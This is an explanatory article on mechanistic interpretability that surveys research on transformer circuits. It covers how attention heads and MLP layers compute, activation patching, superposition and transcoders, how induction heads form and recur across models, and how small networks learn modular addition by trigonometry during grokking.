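# Reverse engineering transformer circuits: reading weights, following training and comparing models

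## What a transformer circuit is and what a finding about one leaves open

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the parts of a neural network compute its outputs. Researchers usually study transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, and usually explain them in terms of circuits. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out an identifiable computation.

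A network's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Researchers have found most circuits by observing activations in a single finished model, on inputs they chose.

### From tokens to logits

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. An embedding matrix, W_E, turns each token into a vector. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all the layers communicate through it.

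Each layer makes two additions to the stream. Attention heads move information from earlier token positions to the current one, and an MLP layer then processes each position separately. In a simplified version of the notation that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use:

x_mid = x + (sum of the outputs of all heads in the layer)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

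The Pythia models, a public family often used in this research, differ slightly from this scheme. They compute the two additions in parallel, so the MLP layer receives x instead of x_mid.

In the MLP layer, one matrix maps the stream to a larger set of hidden units called neurons, typically four for each dimension of the stream. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function that mostly suppresses negative inputs, and a second matrix maps the results back into the stream.

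After the last layer, an unembedding matrix, W_U, converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If p is the probability the model gave the token that came next, the loss on that token is −ln p, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A model that gave 50,000 tokens equal probability would have a loss of about 10.8 nats per token. One that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats per token.

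Because the stream is a plain sum, multiplying the output matrix of an early layer by the input matrix of a later one describes the direct link between them, without running any text through the model. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. This is a little idealised, since real transformers also normalise the stream before each layer uses it. Most of that step can be folded into the neighbouring weights, but one scaling factor still depends on the input.

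### The two matrices of an attention head

An attention head does two separable jobs, and each has its own matrix. For a current position i and a source position j no later than i, the head computes a score:

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

W_Q and W_K are the head's learned query and key matrices. A softmax over the available source positions turns the scores into fractions Aᵢⱼ that sum to one. (Implementations usually divide the scores by a constant first.) The head then adds this vector to the stream at position i:

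outᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ, where W_OV = W_O W_V

The value matrix W_V extracts information from the source position, and the output matrix W_O writes it into the current position. So the QK matrix determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it copies from there.

Multiplying a head's QK and OV matrices by the embedding and unembedding matrices turns each into a table over the vocabulary. The product W_U W_OV W_E gives the amount by which attending to any given token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token. In one-layer models without MLP layers, Elhage and colleagues could read behaviour directly from these tables, including a fault. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Its QK table pairs "keep" with the preposition and its OV table pairs "keep" with the final word, but neither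 relates the preposition to the final word.

This kind of reading is exact, but the tables are very large. A single OV table for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion entries. Reading also gets harder with depth, because heads in a second layer can use the output of heads in the first. That is how induction heads can continue a sequence seen earlier in the text.

### Finding a circuit by ablation and patching

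In larger models, researchers mostly look for circuits by interfering with the computation. Ablation removes a component, or replaces its output with a neutral value such as zero or a dataset average, to see what depends on that component. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another to test its effects.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the logic with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using only two components. A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words and raises the logit of "Prize".

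A researcher runs the model once on "Nobel Peace" (the clean run) and once on two random words (the corrupted run), saving the activations from both. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run, one component at a time, shows which components the behaviour depends on. The model loses the correct answer when the copied component is the head, the neuron or either word embedding. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run shows which component is enough on its own to restore the answer, and only the neuron is. Restoring the head's output alone fails because the neuron also needs the embedding of "Peace", which is still corrupted.

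If either input had been enough by itself, the first experiment would have missed both, because each would have compensated for the loss of the other. Real models contain this kind of redundancy. When researchers ablate certain important heads in GPT-2 small, backup heads perform part of their function, which makes the ablated heads look less important than they were. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup heads made up for about 0.7 of the lost effect.

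### The claims behind the search for circuits

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims about neural networks, which they called speculative. They had worked mainly on InceptionV1, an image classifier.

- **Features.** Features, the properties of the input that a network represents, are its fundamental units, and they correspond to directions in activation space.
- **Circuits.** Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can rigorously study and understand.
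- **Universality.** Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

The evidence for circuits came from InceptionV1, which has neurons that detect curves at particular orientations. The weights that connect an early curve detector to a later one form a curve of positive values surrounded by small or negative values. Olah and colleagues could set such weights by hand and get a detector that closely mimicked the trained one.

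The evidence for universality was much weaker. The same curve detectors appeared in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, but Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal, and it concerned a couple of low-level visual features. If universality held in its strongest form, they wrote, researchers could catalogue features once, in a sort of periodic table, but if it was mostly false, researchers would have to pick a few important models and study each from scratch.

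### One model, one checkpoint, one set of prompts

A typical circuit finding describes only one model, at one checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved at one point in training), on one set of prompts.

The choice of prompts limits a finding the most. Patching detects only the effects of what differs between the clean and the corrupted input. If the prompts swap Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a sentence about national leaders, the experiment finds the components that handle the person and misses any that represent "the answer is a country". A result on one input also doesn't establish what happens on others. Dunefsky and colleagues imagine a patch showing that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. English surnames might activate that later feature too, and Polish surnames might not activate it on other inputs.

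*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard procedure for finding circuits averages its scores over all the examples of a task and returns one circuit. This assumes that the model handles every example by the same mechanism, so the procedure cannot reveal when the model uses different mechanisms for different examples.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied such circuits in five models and six tasks. When the components were heads and whole MLP layers, the circuits that two automated discovery methods found for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components. Circuits that one of those methods found for two different tasks shared 56%. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit under one method, and by 5.4 points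 more under the other. Circuits of individual neurons were far more specific to their task, but they contained mostly different neurons from one prompt to the next. A list of important components therefore does not fully explain how a model does a task.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) also show, in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, that patching one component at a time generally cannot reveal whether a head's effect would stay the same if another head changed, because the experiment never puts the model in the states needed to test this. When they ran the missing interventions on one well-known pair of heads in GPT-2 small, the effect shifted by a median of 2.6% of its typical size, so the problem can be small in practice.

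Li and Subramani also followed a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, through pretraining. The share of each prompt's circuit that recurred across prompts was highest in the first 32 billion tokens and declined after that. A circuit found in the final checkpoint may therefore not describe the model at earlier checkpoints, and it does not show how the circuit formed during training.

These restrictions raise three questions. The first is whether researchers can read a circuit's algorithm from the weights. Weights do not vary with the input, so an algorithm read from them would hold beyond the tested prompts. The second is when in training a circuit forms, and the third is whether it recurs in other models.

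### Three senses of "the same circuit"

The last question has no single answer until "the same circuit" has a definition, and people use the phrase in at least three ways.

In the strictest sense, two models have the same circuit if it uses the same components in the same places. This definition works well for successive checkpoints of one training run, where a given head keeps its identity. It means much less for separately trained models. The heads within a layer add their outputs independently, so their order is arbitrary, and the whole residual stream can be rotated, along with the matrices that read from and write to it, without changing what the model does. Comparing weights entry by entry would therefore miss even a perfect copy whose heads had been reordered or whose residual stream had been rotated.

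In a looser sense, two models match if they run the same algorithm in different components. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) found roughly this in small networks trained on a mathematical task. The networks all learned circuits from one family, but which circuits each network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term weak universality for the same algorithm in different internal representations. They warn that if only this form holds, findings about one model may not transfer to another.

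Two models are the same in the weakest sense when they share only their input-output behaviour. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) hand-coded transformers to decide whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Some sort the list and check the result, while others count and look for duplicates. Sun and Toneva generated 100 variants of each program, with different architectures and weights but the same procedure. Every variant scored above 96%, so accuracy does not distinguish the programs.

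Internal representations could distinguish sorting from counting. Sun and Toneva's measure approaches 1 when two models' representations resemble each other as closely as they resemble modified copies of themselves. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting. It also separated GPT-2 models from Pythia models on a real language task, choosing which of two names completes a sentence, even though both families succeed at it.

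### Why weights look hard to read

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If each neuron stood for one feature, the weight between two neurons would show how one feature affects another. But Olah and colleagues observe that when a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight covers 25 connections that no one can consider separately.

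The standard explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, by letting them overlap. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but for exponentially many that are nearly so. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed the effect in small networks that compress a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

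h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU sets negative values to zero. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features are often active keeps the two most important and drops the rest. When features are rarely active, it stores extra ones at angles to each other. This causes interference, in which one active feature makes others look slightly active. The interference appears as nonzero off-diagonal entries in WᵀW, and the bias b and the ReLU filter out much of it. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far this carries over to real networks. Even so, the hypothesis became the usual reason for thinking that neurons are the wrong units and that the weights between them are unreadable. Some researchers disputed this view in 2026.

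Most work since has tried to separate the overlapping features with a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder passes a model's activations through a much wider hidden layer, in which only a few units can be active at once, and learns to reproduce the original activations. Each hidden unit has a direction in activation space, which ideally corresponds to one feature.

A transcoder has the same shape but a different target. It receives the input of an MLP layer and learns to imitate the layer's output:

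z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Training a transcoder minimises ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term keeps the transcoder's output close to the MLP's and the second keeps few units active. In a blind comparison on a Pythia model, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 random transcoder units interpretable, against 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder.

Transcoders suit circuit work because the direct influence of one transcoder unit on a later one is the product of two factors. The first is the earlier unit's activation, which depends on the input. The second is the dot product of the earlier unit's output weights with the later unit's input weights, which is the same for every input. Dunefsky and colleagues used the same idea to interpret a unit in GPT-2 small without running the model on any text. They multiplied the unit's input weights by the token embeddings,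 and the highest-scoring tokens were fragments such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", the endings of mostly Polish surnames.

Both tools are approximations, and the error can be large. One common measure is the KL divergence, the average of ln(p/q) over tokens drawn from the original model's distribution, where p and q are the probabilities that the original and altered models assign to the token. It is zero when the two models agree. Another measure is loss. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that inserting a sparse autoencoder with 16 million hidden units into GPT-4 worsened its loss to that of a model with a tenth of the pretraining compute. Their more basic objection is that sparse autoencoders and their relatives find structure in activations, while the mechanisms that compute those activations are in the weights, which the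 field has paid little attention to. A transcoder comes closer because it provides weights to read, but those weights belong to a trained imitation rather than to the original model.

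## Induction heads: one circuit found in many models

The best-known circuit found in many language models continues repeated sequences. If a text contains the tokens A B and later A again, the circuit raises the probability that B comes next. It needs two attention heads in different layers, a previous-token head and an induction head. Because it works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training, the circuit is a small algorithm rather than a memorised table of phrases.

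### How the two heads work together

Suppose the text so far is A B C D A, and the model has to predict the sixth token.

1. In an early layer, the previous-token head at each position attends to the position just before it and copies that token's identity forward. The residual stream at position 2 now encodes both its own token, B, and the fact that it follows A.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at position 5 forms its query from the current token, A. Its keys come from the copied information, so the best match is position 2, the position that follows an A.
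3. The induction head copies the token at position 2 into position 5, which raises the logit of B.

A one-layer model cannot do this, because its keys contain information about each token but not about the token before it. The two-layer version shows up in the attention score. After the previous-token head has acted, the stream at source position j includes the term W_OV^prev xⱼ₋₁. The induction head's score for that position therefore includes

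xᵢᵀ W_QK^ind W_OV^prev xⱼ₋₁

The product of the two matrices in the middle compares the current token with the token before the source. If the product gives high scores when the two tokens match, and the induction head's own OV matrix copies what the head attends to, the two heads will continue repeated sequences. Researchers can check both conditions in the weights.

### Reading the connection from the weights

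Elhage and colleagues found the circuit this way in 2021, in a two-layer model without MLP layers. An earlier head's output can feed into a later head's query, key or value, and they measured each kind of connection with a composition score. For keys it is

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

where W_QK belongs to the later head, W_OV belongs to the earlier one, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score for queries uses the transpose of W_QK, and the score for values uses the later head's OV matrix instead. After subtracting the amount expected for random matrices, a high score means that the later head reads from directions the earlier head writes to. In this model the clearest connection ran from one previous-token head in the first layer to the keys of several heads in the second.

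A composition score shows that two heads are connected but not what the connection does, so Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to find out. A vector v is an eigenvector of a matrix M, with eigenvalue λ, if Mv = λv. When M is a head's full OV table, W_U W_OV W_E, a positive λ means that attending to some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination. Copying should therefore produce mostly positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix has about as many negative as positive ones. The same test on the composed QK matrix detects matching between tokens. All the induction heads scored near the positive extreme on both tests.

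This is strong evidence but not proof, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits. Elhage and colleagues also ran the model on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of ordinary language could not help. The heads still attended to the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

A bug in the code for the original composition diagram hid some connections. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also use the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens. Two heads are therefore the minimum for this circuit, and a trained model may spread the computation over more.

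Two models can both have induction heads, judged by behaviour, but run different algorithms. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence in GPT-2 of an algorithm based on position. An earlier head attends to the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position. The induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends there. This requires a model that adds position information to the residual stream, which many do not.

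Composition scores work less well in larger models. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, computed them for GPT-2 small, where earlier work had mapped a circuit for choosing between two names. Given a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should predict "Mary". A duplicate-token head detects that "John" has occurred before. Inhibition heads use this information to stop a later mover head from attending to "John", so the mover head copies "Mary" instead. The pairs of heads known to communicate in this circuit did not reliably have higher composition scores than random pairs.

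They got a clearer signal from the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σₖ sₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

Each piece connects one input direction to one output direction, with strength sₖ. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 pieces. Merullo and colleagues scored each piece separately and found that one or two per head usually accounted for the connection. In one inhibition head, one piece's score for its connection to the mover head was five standard deviations above the average for the inhibition head's pieces. A score for the whole matrix mixes this piece with dozens unrelated to the connection.

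They could pick out much of the known circuit from the weights alone, starting from the dominant piece of one inhibition head. They also found four heads that earlier work had missed, all with strong connections to the mover head. Deleting the dominant piece from an inhibition head usually cut the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7 to 14%.

The pieces carry a signal about position that directs the mover head to avoid either the first name or the second. The same signal helps the model find items in longer lists. When Merullo and colleagues set the signal by hand according to the position of the right answer, the model's accuracy at naming the missing item from a list of three rose from 64% to 86%.

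With this method, Merullo and colleagues found no dominant piece in the connection between a previous-token head and an induction head in GPT-2 small. A plausible reason is that one dimension is enough to encode whether a name came first or second, while an induction head needs many dimensions to recognise any token in the vocabulary. They also could not compute query and key scores for models with rotary position embeddings, which many recent models use. These embeddings rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, so no single QK matrix describes the head at every distance. So although the induction circuit is easy to read from the weights of a small attention-only model, this method does not make it possible to do the same for larger models.

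### The abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour. When a random sequence of tokens repeats, an induction head must attend to the token that came after the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). This definition let them look for induction heads in 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and follow each model through training.

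"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" set out to explain in-context learning, which it defined as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. It measured this as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with more than one layer, the difference stayed below 0.15 nats early in training, then rose abruptly to about 0.4 and remained there. The rise came between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and somewhat earlier in the small models trained for the study. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models, which cannot form the circuit, had neither the heads nor the rise.

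The changes in individual predictions fit the mechanism. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models became better after the transition at completing "Dursleys", a name that had already occurred. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both earlier times.

This is still only a match in timing, and Olsson and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether it was causal. In the first, they changed the architecture so that a single head could match the token before the source. Each head's key became a mixture of two neighbouring keys:

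kⱼ′ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

The model learns α, and σ keeps the proportion between 0 and 1. One-layer models with this change did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models with it acquired in-context learning earlier than two-layer models without it. The second experiment ablated heads one at a time. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads from the start of the transition to the end of training.

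Olsson and colleagues rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but only medium and correlational in large models. In small models with MLP layers, ablating induction heads also reduced in-context learning, but heads and MLP layers may produce some of it together, which makes the effect of removing a head harder to interpret. The researchers did no ablations on their full-scale models. They had about 15 checkpoints for each of these models, spaced at doublings of training time, so two events could look simultaneous when they were not.

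The rival explanation they found most convincing was that the transition may be the point at which a model learns to connect heads across layers in general. Induction heads would then be one of several products of that change, and in a large model the others might matter more. Two years later, in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) still called the match in timing an "interesting coincidence". Researchers have since detected the same transition in the geometry of the loss, which adds evidence about when it happens but not about which heads cause in-context learning.

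### Induction heads or other heads?

Olsson and colleagues argued that some induction heads do more than copy text. This matters because copying names and phrases seems too simple to explain how large models learn tasks from examples. In their 13-billion-parameter model, one head that passed the test on random tokens also attended from a sentence in one language to the matching word in another. Another head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines that followed the same pattern as the current one, such as a colour followed by an animal, even when the words differed. If A and B can be meanings instead of exact tokens, the same mechanism could support abstract learning. But these were selected examples, and they don't establish how much of a large model's in-context learning such heads provide.

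*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) tests the main alternative, function-vector heads.

Function-vector heads produce a compact representation of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as "give the opposite". *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* reports that these heads overlap little with induction heads and sit slightly deeper in the model. It concludes from ablations that function-vector heads drive in-context learning. Function-vector heads also have relatively high induction scores, so the two groups are not entirely separate.

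The two positions may conflict less than they appear to, because researchers use "in-context learning" in two senses. Olsson and colleagues measured how much loss falls between early and late tokens in ordinary text, where names and phrases often repeat. Others measure how well a model performs a task after seeing a few examples, and copying alone often can't solve such tasks. Induction heads could matter a great deal for the first measure and much less for the second.

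### What sets the time of onset

An induction head is useful only if the training text repeats itself. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) separates two aspects of repetition. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. If a sequence of ten tokens has four repeats, and two of them are followed by the same token as before, frequency is 0.4 and reliability is 0.5. Text can score high on one and low on the other. A common word such as "the" recurs often but is often followed by a different word, whereas a person's first name may recur rarely but be reliably followed by the same surname.

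*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* gives evidence that an easier strategy can also delay the circuit. It describes transformers trained on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of each token depends only on the token before it. The models began with uniform predictions, then predicted tokens according to how often each had occurred in the sequence so far, ignoring order. Later they switched rapidly to counting which tokens had followed the current one, which is a statistical form of induction. A model can therefore have learned something useful about the context before the circuit abruptly appears.

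### Previous-token heads across seeds and sizes

If the data largely set the time of onset, models trained on the same data should form the circuit at about the same time, even from different random starting weights. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tested this for attention to the previous token, which he calls 1-back attention. He proposes five ways in which circuits in two models can correspond:

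- **Function.** The components do the same job.
- **Position.** They occupy the same layer, or the same relative depth.
- **Development.** They appear at a similar point in training.
- **Relations.** They interact with other components in the same way.
- **Configuration.** They correspond to similar regions or structures in the space of weights.

Trott regards only function as strictly necessary. The other criteria describe how far the similarity between two circuits extends, and the circuits can match on some but not others.

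His experiment covered nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 checkpoints. For each head he computed the average attention from a token to the one before it, over the sentences of ten English stories:

R = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ Aᵢ,ᵢ₋₁

In all four model sizes, the strongest 1-back attention emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation. Training curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same model size and 0.95 between different sizes. In larger models, this attention started to rise slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

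The heads' positions varied more. In the 14-million-parameter model, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, they showed only some tendency to form in the middle layers. Trott suggests that training may have several stable outcomes for where these heads form. One possible reason is that, in the induction mechanism, a previous-token head only has to come before the heads that use its output, so it can form in more than one layer. The benefit of attending to the previous token, by contrast, depends on the training data, which all the seeds share.

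The timings agree, but the agreement is somewhat less striking than the correlations suggest. Any two curves that stay flat and then rise at about the same time will correlate strongly, and Pythia's early checkpoints come at doublings of the step count, which hides smaller differences in timing. Trott also measured only where the heads attend. He did not ablate them or test whether induction heads use their output, so the results show that the heads develop similarly, but not that they function similarly.

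### Induction heads and attention sinks

Many heads in trained models direct most of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call this token an attention sink. Because attention fractions sum to one, a head must attend to something even when no token is relevant. Elhage and colleagues had already noticed that induction heads attend to the first token when they find no match.

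In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) asked whether induction heads and attention sinks form in a single transition. The study follows three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. According to Xu, OLMo and OLMoE were trained on DCLM, a web corpus, and Pythia was trained on the Pile. Xu planned to use ten checkpoints per model, but OLMoE had only eight.

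Xu tested every head on sequences of random tokens in which one token repeats, A B … A. A head counted as an induction head if it gave B at least 50 times the attention it gave other positions on average. It counted as a sink if it gave the first token at least 30 times as much. The table shows how many training tokens each model had seen at the first checkpoint that met each condition.

| Model | Three induction heads | 10% of heads are sinks | 50% of heads are sinks |
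|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion | 6 billion | 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion | 264 billion | 264 billion |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 billion | 41 billion | 419 billion |

Using the 50% threshold, Xu concludes that induction heads form 10 to 20 times earlier than sinks in the two OLMo models. At the 10% threshold, the gap is about elevenfold in OLMo 1B but only twofold in OLMoE, and no gap is visible in Pythia. OLMoE's first public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, so its induction heads may have formed before then. The separation is clearest in OLMo 1B, where the share of sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints, long after the induction heads had appeared. In the other two models, the share rose gradually. None of the three models had a sink in its first two layers at any checkpoint.

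Xu also found early signs of specialisation. In Pythia's strongest induction head, the effective number of directions the outputs occupied, a measure of how varied they are, rose sharply between 0.1 and 0.5 billion tokens of training. The head began to attend like an induction head later, at some point between 1 and 6 billion tokens. A similar measure on the weights did not predict which heads would become induction heads.

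The behaviour persisted once it had formed, but the heads responsible for it changed during the training run. Of the heads in either the first induction circuit or the final one, only about a third were in both. In OLMo this was because heads joined later, whereas in the other two models strong early heads also dropped out. OLMoE's two strongest early heads began with 165 and 156 times the baseline attention to B and ended with 3 and 1 times. But these circuits contain only a handful of heads, and Xu had one training run per model, so the exact proportions could easily differ in another run.

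Ablation showed that a head can stop attending like an induction head and still matter for induction. In Pythia, removing the heads that later stopped attending this way lowered accuracy on the repeated-token test by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first formed, but had no effect at the end of training, when they had become sinks. In OLMoE, removing the corresponding heads still lowered accuracy by 4.0 points at the end. Its two strongest early heads had become duplicate-token heads, which attend from a token to its previous occurrence. Another head had been a duplicate-token head throughout and never attended like an induction head, yet removing it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. The models solved only 4 to 5% of these prompts at the end of training, so even these small losses were a large share of their accuracy.

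Xu interprets duplicate detection as part of the induction circuit. The position-based version in GPT-2 includes this step, but the standard two-head mechanism does not, because its induction head matches the current token directly against the copied information. It is still unclear what the duplicate-token heads contribute in OLMoE. A search based only on induction-like attention would have missed them.

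## Modular addition: small networks read completely from their weights

Modular addition means computing (a + b) mod p, the remainder after dividing a + b by p. A clock adds hours mod 12, so three hours after eleven o'clock is two o'clock. With p = 113 there are only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can run a small network on every one and compare all its outputs with those of a proposed algorithm. No set of experiments can cover everything an induction head might do, because a language model can receive any text.

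Small networks can memorise their training pairs for this task long before they generalise to unseen ones. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons on 30% of the pairs. The network soon answered all its training pairs correctly but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

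### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network adds by trigonometry, in three steps.

1. The embedding matrix represents each number by its cosine and sine at a few frequencies. For the input a these are cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number. Each frequency arranges the numbers evenly around a circle, in a different order.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two inputs into the cosine and sine of their sum:

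   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

   and the logit for c is a weighted sum of these cosines over the frequencies.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, which happens when c is the correct remainder.

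Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. The sum is 9, so the answer should be 2. At k = 1, each number is 2π/7, or about 51.4 degrees, further round the circle than the one before. The cosine and sine are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. The identities give

cos(9w) = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22

sin(9w) = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97

These are also the cosine and sine of 2w, so the rotation has wrapped round to 2 without any division. The table shows how much each frequency adds to each answer's logit, with equal weights.

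| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to select 2, but 2 leads the nearest wrong answers by only 0.38. With p = 113, the nearest wrong answer would score 0.998 at any single frequency, and a tiny error could change the result. Adding frequencies helps because the wrong answers that score well differ from one frequency to the next. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five of the 56 available frequencies.

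### How the weights and ablations confirmed it

The first evidence came from a Fourier transform, which measures how much of each frequency a list of numbers contains. Nanda and colleagues applied it to the embedding matrix across the 113 inputs and found only six frequencies of significant size. Five of them, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, reappeared later in the network. The team then multiplied the MLP layer's output matrix by the unembedding matrix to get a direct map from neurons to logits. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced this map with an error of less than 0.55% of its size.

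These results concern the weights at the two ends of the network. For the middle, the researchers used activations on all the inputs. Along the ten directions, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explained 93 to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activations. A sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

Nanda and colleagues used ablations to test whether the network depended on this structure. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, but removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the part of the logits that the algorithm didn't explain was making the predictions slightly worse. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas that each used a single frequency, and the loss rose by only 3%.

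The formulas describe what the neurons compute but not how ReLU produces a product of two inputs. According to *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), Yip and colleagues later addressed this gap by interpreting the ReLU layer as a form of numerical integration, which they used to bound the network's error.

### The circuit grows before test accuracy rises

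Once they knew which frequencies the final network used, Nanda and colleagues could return to earlier checkpoints and measure how far each one relied on them. They called such quantities progress measures and defined two:

- **Restricted loss** keeps only the terms for the sum at the five frequencies in the logits. It falls as the generalising circuit improves.
- **Excluded loss** removes the five frequencies and measures the loss on the training pairs. It rises as the network relies less on memorised answers.

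In the first 1,400 epochs, training loss and excluded loss fell together, which means that the network was memorising. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, training loss and test loss both stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall because the circuit was forming. Test loss dropped suddenly only in the next phase, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, when the network removed the memorised solution.

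Weight decay, a training rule that continually shrinks the weights, probably drives both changes. The trigonometric circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so weight decay favours it. The sum of the squared weights fell while the circuit was forming and fell more sharply during the cleanup. Networks trained without weight decay or another form of regularisation did not grok. With enough training data, training and test loss fell together, with no delay.

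Barez and colleagues describe later work that treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient generalising one. This account correctly predicted two new effects. In "ungrokking", a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on too little data. In "semi-grokking", the delayed jump reaches only partial accuracy. Other researchers induced or prevented grokking by controlling the size of the initial weights.

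For induction heads, the evidence from training was mostly that two changes happened at about the same time. In modular addition, the internal change clearly came first. But the method requires already understanding the final circuit, and Nanda and colleagues say their measures cannot predict when test accuracy will jump.

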